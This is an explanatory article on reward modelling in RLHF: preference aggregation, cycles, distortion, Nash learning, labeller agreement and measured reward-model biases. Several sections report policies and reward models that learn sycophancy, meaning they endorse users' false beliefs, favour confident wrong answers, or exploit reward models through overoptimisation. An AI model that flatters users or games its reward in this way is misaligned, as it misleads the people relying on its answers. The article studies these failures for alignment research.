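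Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested whether the Borda result holds in a real network. Their simulated population has the same proportions as the example above, but the options A, B and C are now blue, red and green, a model's possible favourite colours. They drew 2,048 comparisons and fitted a reward model built from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They then trained another copy of Gemma against that reward model with PPO. The trained policy answered red, the equivalent of B, with probability close to 1. When they left green out of the dataset, the same procedure produced a policy that answered blue.

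The Borda ranking can therefore appear with a finite sample and an ordinary network. But this was an easy case for the theorem, with one prompt, three one-word responses and plenty of labels for every pair. On open-ended prompts, where most pairs of responses have no label, the fitted scores are unlikely to follow Borda scores so exactly.

### Cycles

Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no response beats both of the others.

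No reward function can reproduce these three win rates. Odds of 2 to 1 require a score difference of log 2 for each pair, so the three differences around the cycle should add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

for any scores whatsoever. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Unlike the Borda theorem, this argument needs no assumption about the amount of data or the network, because it applies to anything that assigns one number to each response.

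In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) connect cycles to the features φ from which a reward model computes its score. Let p be the true share of judges who prefer one response to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that φ cannot tell apart. The excess loss, which is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every p, splits exactly into two parts:

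excess loss = E[ D_KL( p ‖ p_φ ) ] + E[ D_KL( p_φ ‖ σ(Δr) ) ]

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that a single score could produce. The cycle shows how the two are related. If φ cannot distinguish A from C, the merged response beats B two thirds of the time when it is A and one third of the time when it is C. These average to an even split, so the cycle no longer appears in the remaining preferences.

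| What φ distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss (nats per comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B from the other two | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| All three responses | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In this case, richer features move error from the embedding loss to the agreement cost without changing the total. Dong and colleagues prove that, in general, adding features never increases a measure of the embedding loss and never decreases a lower bound on the agreement cost. They do not prove that the agreement cost itself always rises.

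Dong and colleagues then measured both terms on synthetic data and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of features grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, which they take as a sign that richer representations can harm the fit.

If the larger set of features contains the smaller one, as the theory assumes, every reward function available with the smaller set is also available with the larger, so the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons cannot rise. An increase in the total must therefore come from imperfect fitting, such as stopping gradient descent too early. Richer features can also do worse on new comparisons through overfitting, but that has nothing to do with cycles. A positive agreement cost doesn't prove that majorities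 form a cycle either. In the example where A beat both rivals, there was no cycle, yet no set of scores matched the three win rates.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When the model can score each response independently, the Borda rule at least respects unanimity. If every judge prefers one response to another, the preferred one also beats any third response at least as often, so its Borda score is higher. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for Bradley-Terry and a wide family of other losses. For each of these losses, there is a set of responses and judges for which every judge prefers one response to another but the fitted reward reverses their order.

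Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause with an example that needs only one judge. In the numerical version here, responses have two features, which the judge weights at 0.1 and 1. The fitted weights can point in any direction, but their squares must add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Value to the judge | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
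| E | (1, 0) | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| F | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| G | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The judge prefers G to F, but the reward model scores F higher. Two of the three comparisons involve E, which differs from the others mainly in the first feature. Because the total weight is limited, the fit lowers the loss most by putting nearly all the weight on that feature, even though this reverses the judge's ranking of F and G, which differ only slightly.

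When judges disagree, the loss limits the weights even without an explicit rule. Large weights produce large score differences, and a large difference on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever response it favours. The same trade-off between comparisons can then occur. Ge and colleagues' original example has two groups of judges and six responses.

A more flexible reward function does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their construction for polynomials uses three judges who agree on only one pair of responses, and the two responses in that pair have almost identical features. The construction uses more responses as the degree grows, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. These cases are carefully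 arranged, and the proofs do not show how often a large network trained end to end would reverse a unanimous preference. But responses with nearly identical features can differ in important ways, for example when one gives the right drug dose and the other gives a wrong one.

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward does respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Real comparisons do not meet this condition, though developers could get closer to it by selecting or reweighting pairs. Even when the condition holds, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

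### Strength of preference and distortion

Comparisons also hide how much the choice matters to each judge. One judge's consistency across repeated choices gives some indication of this, but pooled labels mix each judge's consistency with agreement between judges. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how large the resulting loss can be. In their model, each judge assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(κ(u(y) − u(y'))), where κ sets how sharply choices depend on utility. At κ ≈ 4.6, a judge picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons.

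Suppose 19% of judges value one divisive response at 1 and all its rivals at 0, while the other 81% value the divisive response at 0 and every rival at 0.1. At this κ, the 19% almost always choose the divisive response, but the 81% choose against it only 61% of the time because their preference is weak. Across all judges, each pair of responses splits evenly. The labels look the same as if every judge were indifferent, yet the divisive response has an average utility of 0.19 and its rivals only 0.08.

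Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that a method produces, in the worst case over populations. If each judge gives only one comparison, no method can identify the divisive response in this example, however many judges take part. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that every method has a distortion of at least

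(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many responses. For κ ≈ 4.6 this is 2.34.

The standard pipeline does worse than this minimum. Without a KL penalty, it puts all probability on the response with the highest Borda score, and for large κ its distortion is between about κ and about κ²/4. DPO has the same distortion in this model.

A limit on the KL divergence can make distortion much worse. For example, a popular response may appear in nearly all comparisons even though the reference policy almost never gives it. The policy cannot move far enough to give it often, so it has to choose between two others, one that most judges find tolerable and a niche one that a few judges love and everyone else finds worthless. Both have been compared almost entirely with the popular response, and both nearly always lose. If the few enthusiasts give the niche response slightly more wins, it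 gets the higher score. At κ = 10, two enthusiasts in every 10,000 judges can be enough, even when the tolerable response's average utility is 500 times as high. In such cases distortion grows exponentially with κ, and for some ways of choosing pairs it has no upper limit.

In this construction, the popular response must appear in the comparisons over 20,000 times as often as either of the others. The result is better read as a warning about the risk of labelling one set of responses and choosing from another than as a forecast of typical losses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the standard pipeline can perform when the labelled pairs come from the reference policy.

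### More information from each judge

A simple remedy is to record which labels came from the same person. In the example of the divisive response, a judge who has chosen it over one rival will choose it over another 61% of the time, whereas an indifferent judge would do so 50% of the time. We can therefore tell that the response divides people if each judge makes two comparisons, but not if each makes only one, however many judges we ask.

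They do not show which side feels more strongly. If 19% of judges strongly opposed the response and the rest mildly favoured it, the figure would again be 61%. Telling these cases apart requires further assumptions. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, when preferences are linear in known features and meet some mild conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. In a related model, asking judges to pick the best of three responses is also enough. Developers could then maximise average utility or give more weight to the people who are worst served.

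Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional reward models, which use ordinary labels but estimate a range of possible scores for each response, much like the earlier model that gives a probability to each rating. The range can reveal disagreement only if the labels contain some trace of it, and in the example of the divisive response, single anonymous comparisons contain none.

### Preference as a game between policies

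Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a score for each response. It uses a model of pairwise preference and looks for a policy that does well against every opponent:

max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π')

P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to a response from π'. In practice, training approaches this solution by self-play, comparing the policy's responses with each other. For a fixed set of responses and no KL penalty, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. If one response beats each of the others by a majority, the policy always gives it, so the judges in the first example would get A. In the cycle, the policy gives each of A, B and C a third of the time.

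Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a third copy of Gemma with a method from this family. This copy answered blue, the majority's choice, whether or not green was in the dataset. With cyclic preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the policy trained against a reward model settled on green, even though the preferences favoured no colour overall.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per judge. The proof uses an inequality that holds for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1:

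σ(κ(u − v)) − ½ ≤ κu/4 − c·v, where c = σ(κ) − ½

The game is symmetric, so its solution wins at least half the time against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Let u be the utility of a response from the solution and v that of a response from the best policy. The left side then averages at least zero, and so does the right side. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most κ/(4c) times the solution's, and this factor is the same 2.34 for κ ≈ 4.6. The bound holds for any reference policy, any limit on the KL divergence and any way of choosing pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of selection.

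The guarantee applies only to the average over all judges, so it does not protect the 40% who rank A last. Exact duplicates do not change the result of Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address the problem with averaging across users by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. If half of users value only one response and half value only another, no single policy for all users can achieve an average utility above 0.5, but a policy that depends on the group can reach 1. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings that a language model playing different personas gave to six answers to a question. They treated the ratings as true utilities and simulated one comparison per rater.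 The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group when choices follow the ratings without error.

| Policy | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Policy that depends on the user's groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

With error-free choices, κ and the theoretical bound are both infinite, yet the measured losses are modest. At κ = 4, where the bound for the whole population is 2.07, Nash learning's figures for the worst-served group were 1.27 and 1.32. The experiments did not include a policy trained against a reward model, so they do not show how close the standard pipeline comes to its own worst case. In the coffee study, Nash learning gave higher average utility than picking a coffee uniformly at random, but lower utility for several groups.

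## Measurements of human labels and of trained reward models

Researchers can measure how often judges err or disagree, for example by asking several people to compare the same two responses. They can also test a trained reward model by giving it two responses that differ in one known respect and seeing which scores higher.

### How often judges agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on which response was better 72.6% of the time. Labellers whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, and whose labels it didn't use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on summaries of Reddit posts. *TaP* (2025), which proposes a way to generate preference data automatically, compared people with language models on 300 samples.

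| Judges and material | Agreement |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers, training group | 73% |
| InstructGPT labellers, held-out group | 77% |
| Summary labellers | 72% |
| Researchers, two summaries from one trained policy | about 65% |
| Researchers, a supervised model's summary against a person's | about 80% |
| Researchers, after discussing the pair | about 95% |
| People, *TaP* samples | nearly 80% |
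| Language models, *TaP* samples | over 90% |

Even the researchers who wrote the summarisation task agreed only 65% of the time on two summaries from the same trained policy. Developers have to label pairs like these when they collect on-policy comparisons, so fresh labels may be noisier than the usual figure of 73% suggests. Discussion raised agreement to 95%. Many of the disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, though some researchers may have just given in. The high agreement between language models is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they may share biases.

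Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had learned more than the habits of particular labellers.

A reward model can agree with human judges more often than they agree with each other, so a model with 72.4% accuracy may not have reached its limit even though the labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. If a share p of judges prefer the more popular response in a pair, two random judges agree with probability p² + (1−p)², while a model that always picks the popular response agrees with a random judge with probability p. If p were the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement would imply p ≈ 0.84, so the limit on accuracy would be about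 84%. If judges were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 72.6%. Every other pattern gives a limit between these two.

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough labels, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Assuming researchers and labellers judge alike, voting would raise agreement to about 78% if p were the same for every pair, and not at all if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous and evenly split ones. The result is closer to the first case, so for summaries much of the noise seems to be individual error that voting removes, and a reward model that only matches the labellers' agreement rate probably has room to improve.

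### Carelessness and lasting disagreement

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise caused by inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines from disagreement caused by differences in people's beliefs and experiences. Better guidelines can reduce the noise but will not make people with different values agree.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that developers can measure the two separately if they show some judges the same pair twice. Let D_diff be the probability that two different judges disagree about a pair, and D_same the probability that one judge gives different answers on two occasions. Then

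τ = 2 · (D_diff − D_same)

where τ is the amount of lasting disagreement. It equals the variance between judges' average answers, when a vote for one response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1.

In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, two different judges disagree 48% of the time. If every judge answers at random with the same 60–40 odds, one judge's two answers also differ 48% of the time, and τ is 0. If all the judges have firm preferences, nobody changes their answer, and τ is 0.96.

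Public datasets seldom allow even simpler comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked for datasets in which different groups had labelled the same items. MultiPref was suitable because each of its 10,461 comparisons has two labels from crowdworkers and two from screened experts. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores without identifying the annotators. The groups that could be compared disagreed substantially about individual items, but this disagreement did not show in rankings of a handful of models.

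Another approach is to ask annotators why they disagreed, as *ToxiREX* (2026) did for labels of toxic online comments. Depending on the question, annotators gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments. After the researchers corrected errors and counted answers that the annotators accepted as equally right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The result may not carry over to preference pairs, because two different descriptions of a comment can both be right, but a judge comparing two responses has to choose one.

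Some labels may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who have no view but answer because the task requires it, and others who form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. It recommends excluding or downweighting labels from annotators with no view, which repeated questions can expose. But repetition would not expose a judge who always picks the longer response when unsure, since that judge is consistent. Ratings and rankings of the same material also imply significantly different preferences, whether people or AI systems supply them, according to a finding cited in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

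*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements to see which words they read, and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. Skimming could still make labels less reliable, because two annotators who skim may agree because they both react to the same surface features.

### Agreement with the user

Comparing judges with each other cannot reveal an error that most of them share. A well-documented example is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that, in existing human preference data, raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that the effect remained after controls for truthfulness and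 other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two explanations. Judges may like a response that sounds supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and fail to see the mistake. The second explanation implies that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. This is still a conjecture, but developers could test it by giving the same pairs to the prompt's writer and to somebody else.

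### Testing reward models with matched responses

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models to find out which of these habits carry over to the scoring function. Four were recent models, three from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small network.

Length is the best-known bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Singhal and others showing that learned rewards rise with length and that policies trained on them become wordy. The strength of the link between length and score varies greatly between reward models. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.61 for the OpenAssistant model and 0.27 for one of Skywork's. Squaring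 these gives the share of the variation in ranks associated with length, about 37% and 7%.

A correlation alone does not prove a bias, because longer responses may be better. Fein and colleagues therefore held correctness fixed. For school mathematics problems, they took a correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had a language model pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Padding made the OpenAssistant model more likely to score the correct solution above the incorrect one. It made several newer models less likely to do so, and they sometimes scored the incorrect solution above the padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. One of these newer models was the Skywork model with the correlation of 0.27, so a reward model can give longer responses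 higher scores on average and still penalise padding.

All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model scored a confident wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. A policy trained against these models would learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

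To measure sycophancy, the researchers used only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt and recorded how often the suggested answer scored highest instead.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58% | over 99% |
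| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen Institute model comes closest to plain sycophancy, since it endorsed nearly every right suggestion and most of the wrong ones. The OpenAssistant model's results are harder to interpret, because any change to the prompt may have disrupted its scores. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 60% even when the user named the right answer.

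Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. The score is the product of the head's weights and the hidden state φ. They averaged φ over responses with a trait, such as padding, subtracted the average over responses without it, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They then replaced φ with φ − (p·φ)p, which removes the hidden state's component along p. This significantly reduced the biases against padding and doubt, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one percentage point. It did not work for sycophancy. Removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with right ones, presumably because the network represents the two similarly.

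### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

A matched test can find only the biases that somebody thought to test. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for biases without choosing them in advance. They had ten leading public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3.

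Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The model built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety datasets, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

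The researchers compared the reward models with 12,515 volunteers, who had made 1.8 million choices on a website between pairs drawn from 7,530 things, people and concepts. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between two reward models. The volunteers ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, and the models ranked it 6,591st. The volunteers were not a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a slightly different question, so the comparison is more useful for finding extreme cases like this one than for measuring overall accuracy.

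Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, though people were not judging frequency. This is partly because positive words are common in English. For the question about the "best" thing, all ten models showed the effect, but only two did after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. For the "worst" thing, the same control raised the number from seven to eight. The evidence for a preference for common words, apart from how positive they are, is therefore mixed.

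There are too many longer responses to score them all, so Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring ones by repeatedly swapping tokens. In the Gemma-based model, "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, and the search found that putting asterisks around it, the usual marks for bold text, raised the score to 9.0. If the scores followed the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the version with asterisks by about 89 to 1. Many of the highest-scoring longer texts were ungrammatical. Like response D in the earlier example, they had high scores that probably no judge's comparison supported.

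### Values carried over from the base model

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where differences like the one between "love" and "freedom" come from. They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about good things and half about bad ones. They used a psychologists' word list that separates words about individual achievement, such as "success", from words about relationships, such as "friends". For questions about good things, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about bad things.

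The underlying language models showed the same difference before reward-model training. Llama assigned relatively more probability to achievement words and Gemma to relationship words, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

The researchers built their own reward models on a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings to rule out differences in training. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between them was widest early on, narrowed over the first few thousand steps, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs on another dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to remove most of it. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

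Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. The two reward models learned from the same labels, so the judges cannot account for the difference between them. Few preference pairs are likely to contain one-word answers to such questions, so the scores depend on how the network generalises, and therefore on the original network from which training began. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap in existing models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models used an extra training term that preserves the original network's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

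### How a small label bias grows

The bias in the labels and the bias in the final policy can differ greatly in size. Shapira and colleagues derive the relationship between the two from the closed form of the optimal policy. Suppose judges prefer a response that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it 55% of the time, and the responses are otherwise alike. A Bradley-Terry fit then scores the endorsing responses higher by log(55/45), or about 0.2, and policy training multiplies the odds of endorsing by exp(0.2/β). The results below assume that the reference policy endorses the belief 30% of the time.

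| β | Odds multiplied by | Endorsing responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

A bias of five percentage points in the labels can thus lead the policy to endorse the belief almost every time. The result also depends on how often the reference policy endorses it. If that rate were only 1%, the optimised policy would reach 7% at β = 0.1.

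When scores vary within each group, the share of responses with some trait g changes by

Cov( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z

where g is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the others. The covariance is over the reference policy's responses, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over them. Training therefore makes a trait more common if responses with it have a higher average value of exp(r/β). This is not the same as having a higher average score. Suppose 90% of endorsing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so clumsy that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsing responses then have a slightly lower average score than corrections. At β = 1 training still makes endorsement more common, because the exponential gives the clumsy responses very little weight. Only a β above about 10 would reverse this. Comparing average scores is reliable only when optimisation is weak.

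Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models give endorsing responses higher scores. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts. They scored these with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

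As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more endorsement on the prompts where endorsement had the higher average score, and less on the others. The size of the bias is less certain than its direction, because Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two groups of responses and did not control for tone or length. The endorsing responses may have scored well partly for their encouraging tone.

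One proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every response that endorses a false belief. The smallest amount that prevents an increase in endorsement is β·log(m₁/m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over endorsing and correcting responses. In the example with the 55% bias, this amount equals the original difference of 0.2. A program has to detect endorsement during training, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

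### Correcting one bias and creating another

Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can succeed on the trait it targets and still make the policy worse. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against one of the Skywork reward models, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They did four runs at each of three penalty sizes, one of which was zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
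|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have called the correction a success. Confidence probably rose because hedging takes words and the reward model already favoured responses without it. Length is also linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, though Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in it in their training runs.

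The way researchers measure a bias can also make a correction look better than it is. One published method reduced the average correlation between length and reward across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But policy training and best-of-n sampling compare responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues measured the correlation within prompts and found that the correction had made all four recent reward models penalise length, and that three had a stronger bias than before.

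Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend optimising against the corrected model, by best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different reference policies, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the output. This can rule out new biases only in the traits measured.

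They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can establish whether a correction worked, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set. In the proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same and change only the reference policy. The correction raises the optimised policy's true reward for some reference policies and lowers it for others.

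Response D shows how the reference policy can make such a difference. When the reference policy produced D with probability 0.001, the optimal policy at β = 1 produced it about 91% of the time. If the reference probability were one in a billion instead, the optimal policy would produce D about 0.001% of the time. A test set that included D would expose its mistaken score of 10 in both cases, but we couldn't tell from that score which optimal policy would produce D often.

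## Trials in which people judged the finished policy

A more direct test of an optimised policy is to have people judge its responses. They compare each one with a response from another source, such as the supervised model or a human writer. Researchers then report the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges preferred the policy's response.

The best-known trials of whole pipelines date from 2017 to 2022. In these, people supplied the preference labels, and the fitted reward model's score was the only reward apart from the KL penalty. Developers have since used AI judges for much of the labelling, adopted GRPO and DPO, and added rewards for answers that can be checked. The older systems are therefore better evidence of what a preference reward does by itself, but not of how large its effect would be today.

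### Simulated robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues measured success in most of their tests with existing reward functions rather than human judges. The tests used eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and the reward functions were hidden from the learning system and used only for this measurement. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then compared pairs of video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair.

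With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the system nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each and gave mixed results. In Qbert the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than reinforcement learning on the real score. An untrained policy moving at random seldom scores because it seldom overtakes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

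The researchers then taught three behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered videos as evidence. Videos are enough for a backflip because anyone can see whether the robot lands upright. Text is harder to judge, and later trials needed a more formal design.

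### Summaries that readers preferred

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries, trained policies with PPO, and asked labellers whether they preferred a policy's summary or the author's. Labellers preferred the summary from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large that was trained to imitate the authors' summaries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these results imply that labellers would choose the smaller model's summary over the larger one's about 67% of the time.

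Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from the two policies' identities and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. The larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, still beat the posters' own summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five percentage points less than before the correction. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

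A win over human writing also depends on how good the human writing is. On a dataset of news articles, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average rating of 6.23 out of 7, and the news site's own highlights 5.54. The researchers examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers most strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they included information that was not in the article. The labellers' choices were therefore reasonable, and the human-written highlights were a low standard for comparison.

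The same project showed that overoptimisation occurs with human judges as well as simulated ones. Using an earlier reward model, the researchers trained policies with a range of KL penalty weights and had labellers compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. At a KL divergence of about 250, the summaries were long, poor and full of odd phrasing, though they still gave the gist of the post. The two final policies had moved only 14 and 18 nats from the supervised model.

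Labellers also judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n to be similar in quality when both methods reached the same average reward. PPO had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model at that reward, so the same KL divergence can correspond to different summary quality under different methods.

### What each stage added to InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to compare responses to prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The largest InstructGPT model, also with 175 billion, had these results against other versions of GPT-3 of the same size:

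| Rival | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The comparison with plain GPT-3 overstates the effect of training. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt, without changing the model's parameters, cuts the odds that people prefer the trained policy from about 5.7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. That closes nearly half the gap on the Bradley-Terry scale.

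The 73% result against the supervised model is the most informative about the reward model and PPO, because InstructGPT started from the same kind of supervised training. But it does not show that comparing responses is a better use of labellers' time than writing them, because the supervised model learned only from demonstrations, while InstructGPT also learned from rankings. A fair test would train the supervised model on extra demonstrations that took as much labour as the rankings. Stiennon and colleagues considered such a test for summaries but decided it would cost too much, since their comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

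The InstructGPT trial tested more than whether the policy had learned its labellers' habits. Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Ouyang and colleagues also changed the labelling instructions, which prioritised helpfulness to the user during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

The win rates did not reflect every effect of training. After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests common-sense text completion, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the PPO updates removed much of this loss and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the model still trailed on the other three. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it reduced the reward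 significantly and never fully restored the reading scores. Labellers' preferences hardly changed when the researchers added the pretraining text, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have missed both the drop in benchmark scores and their partial recovery.

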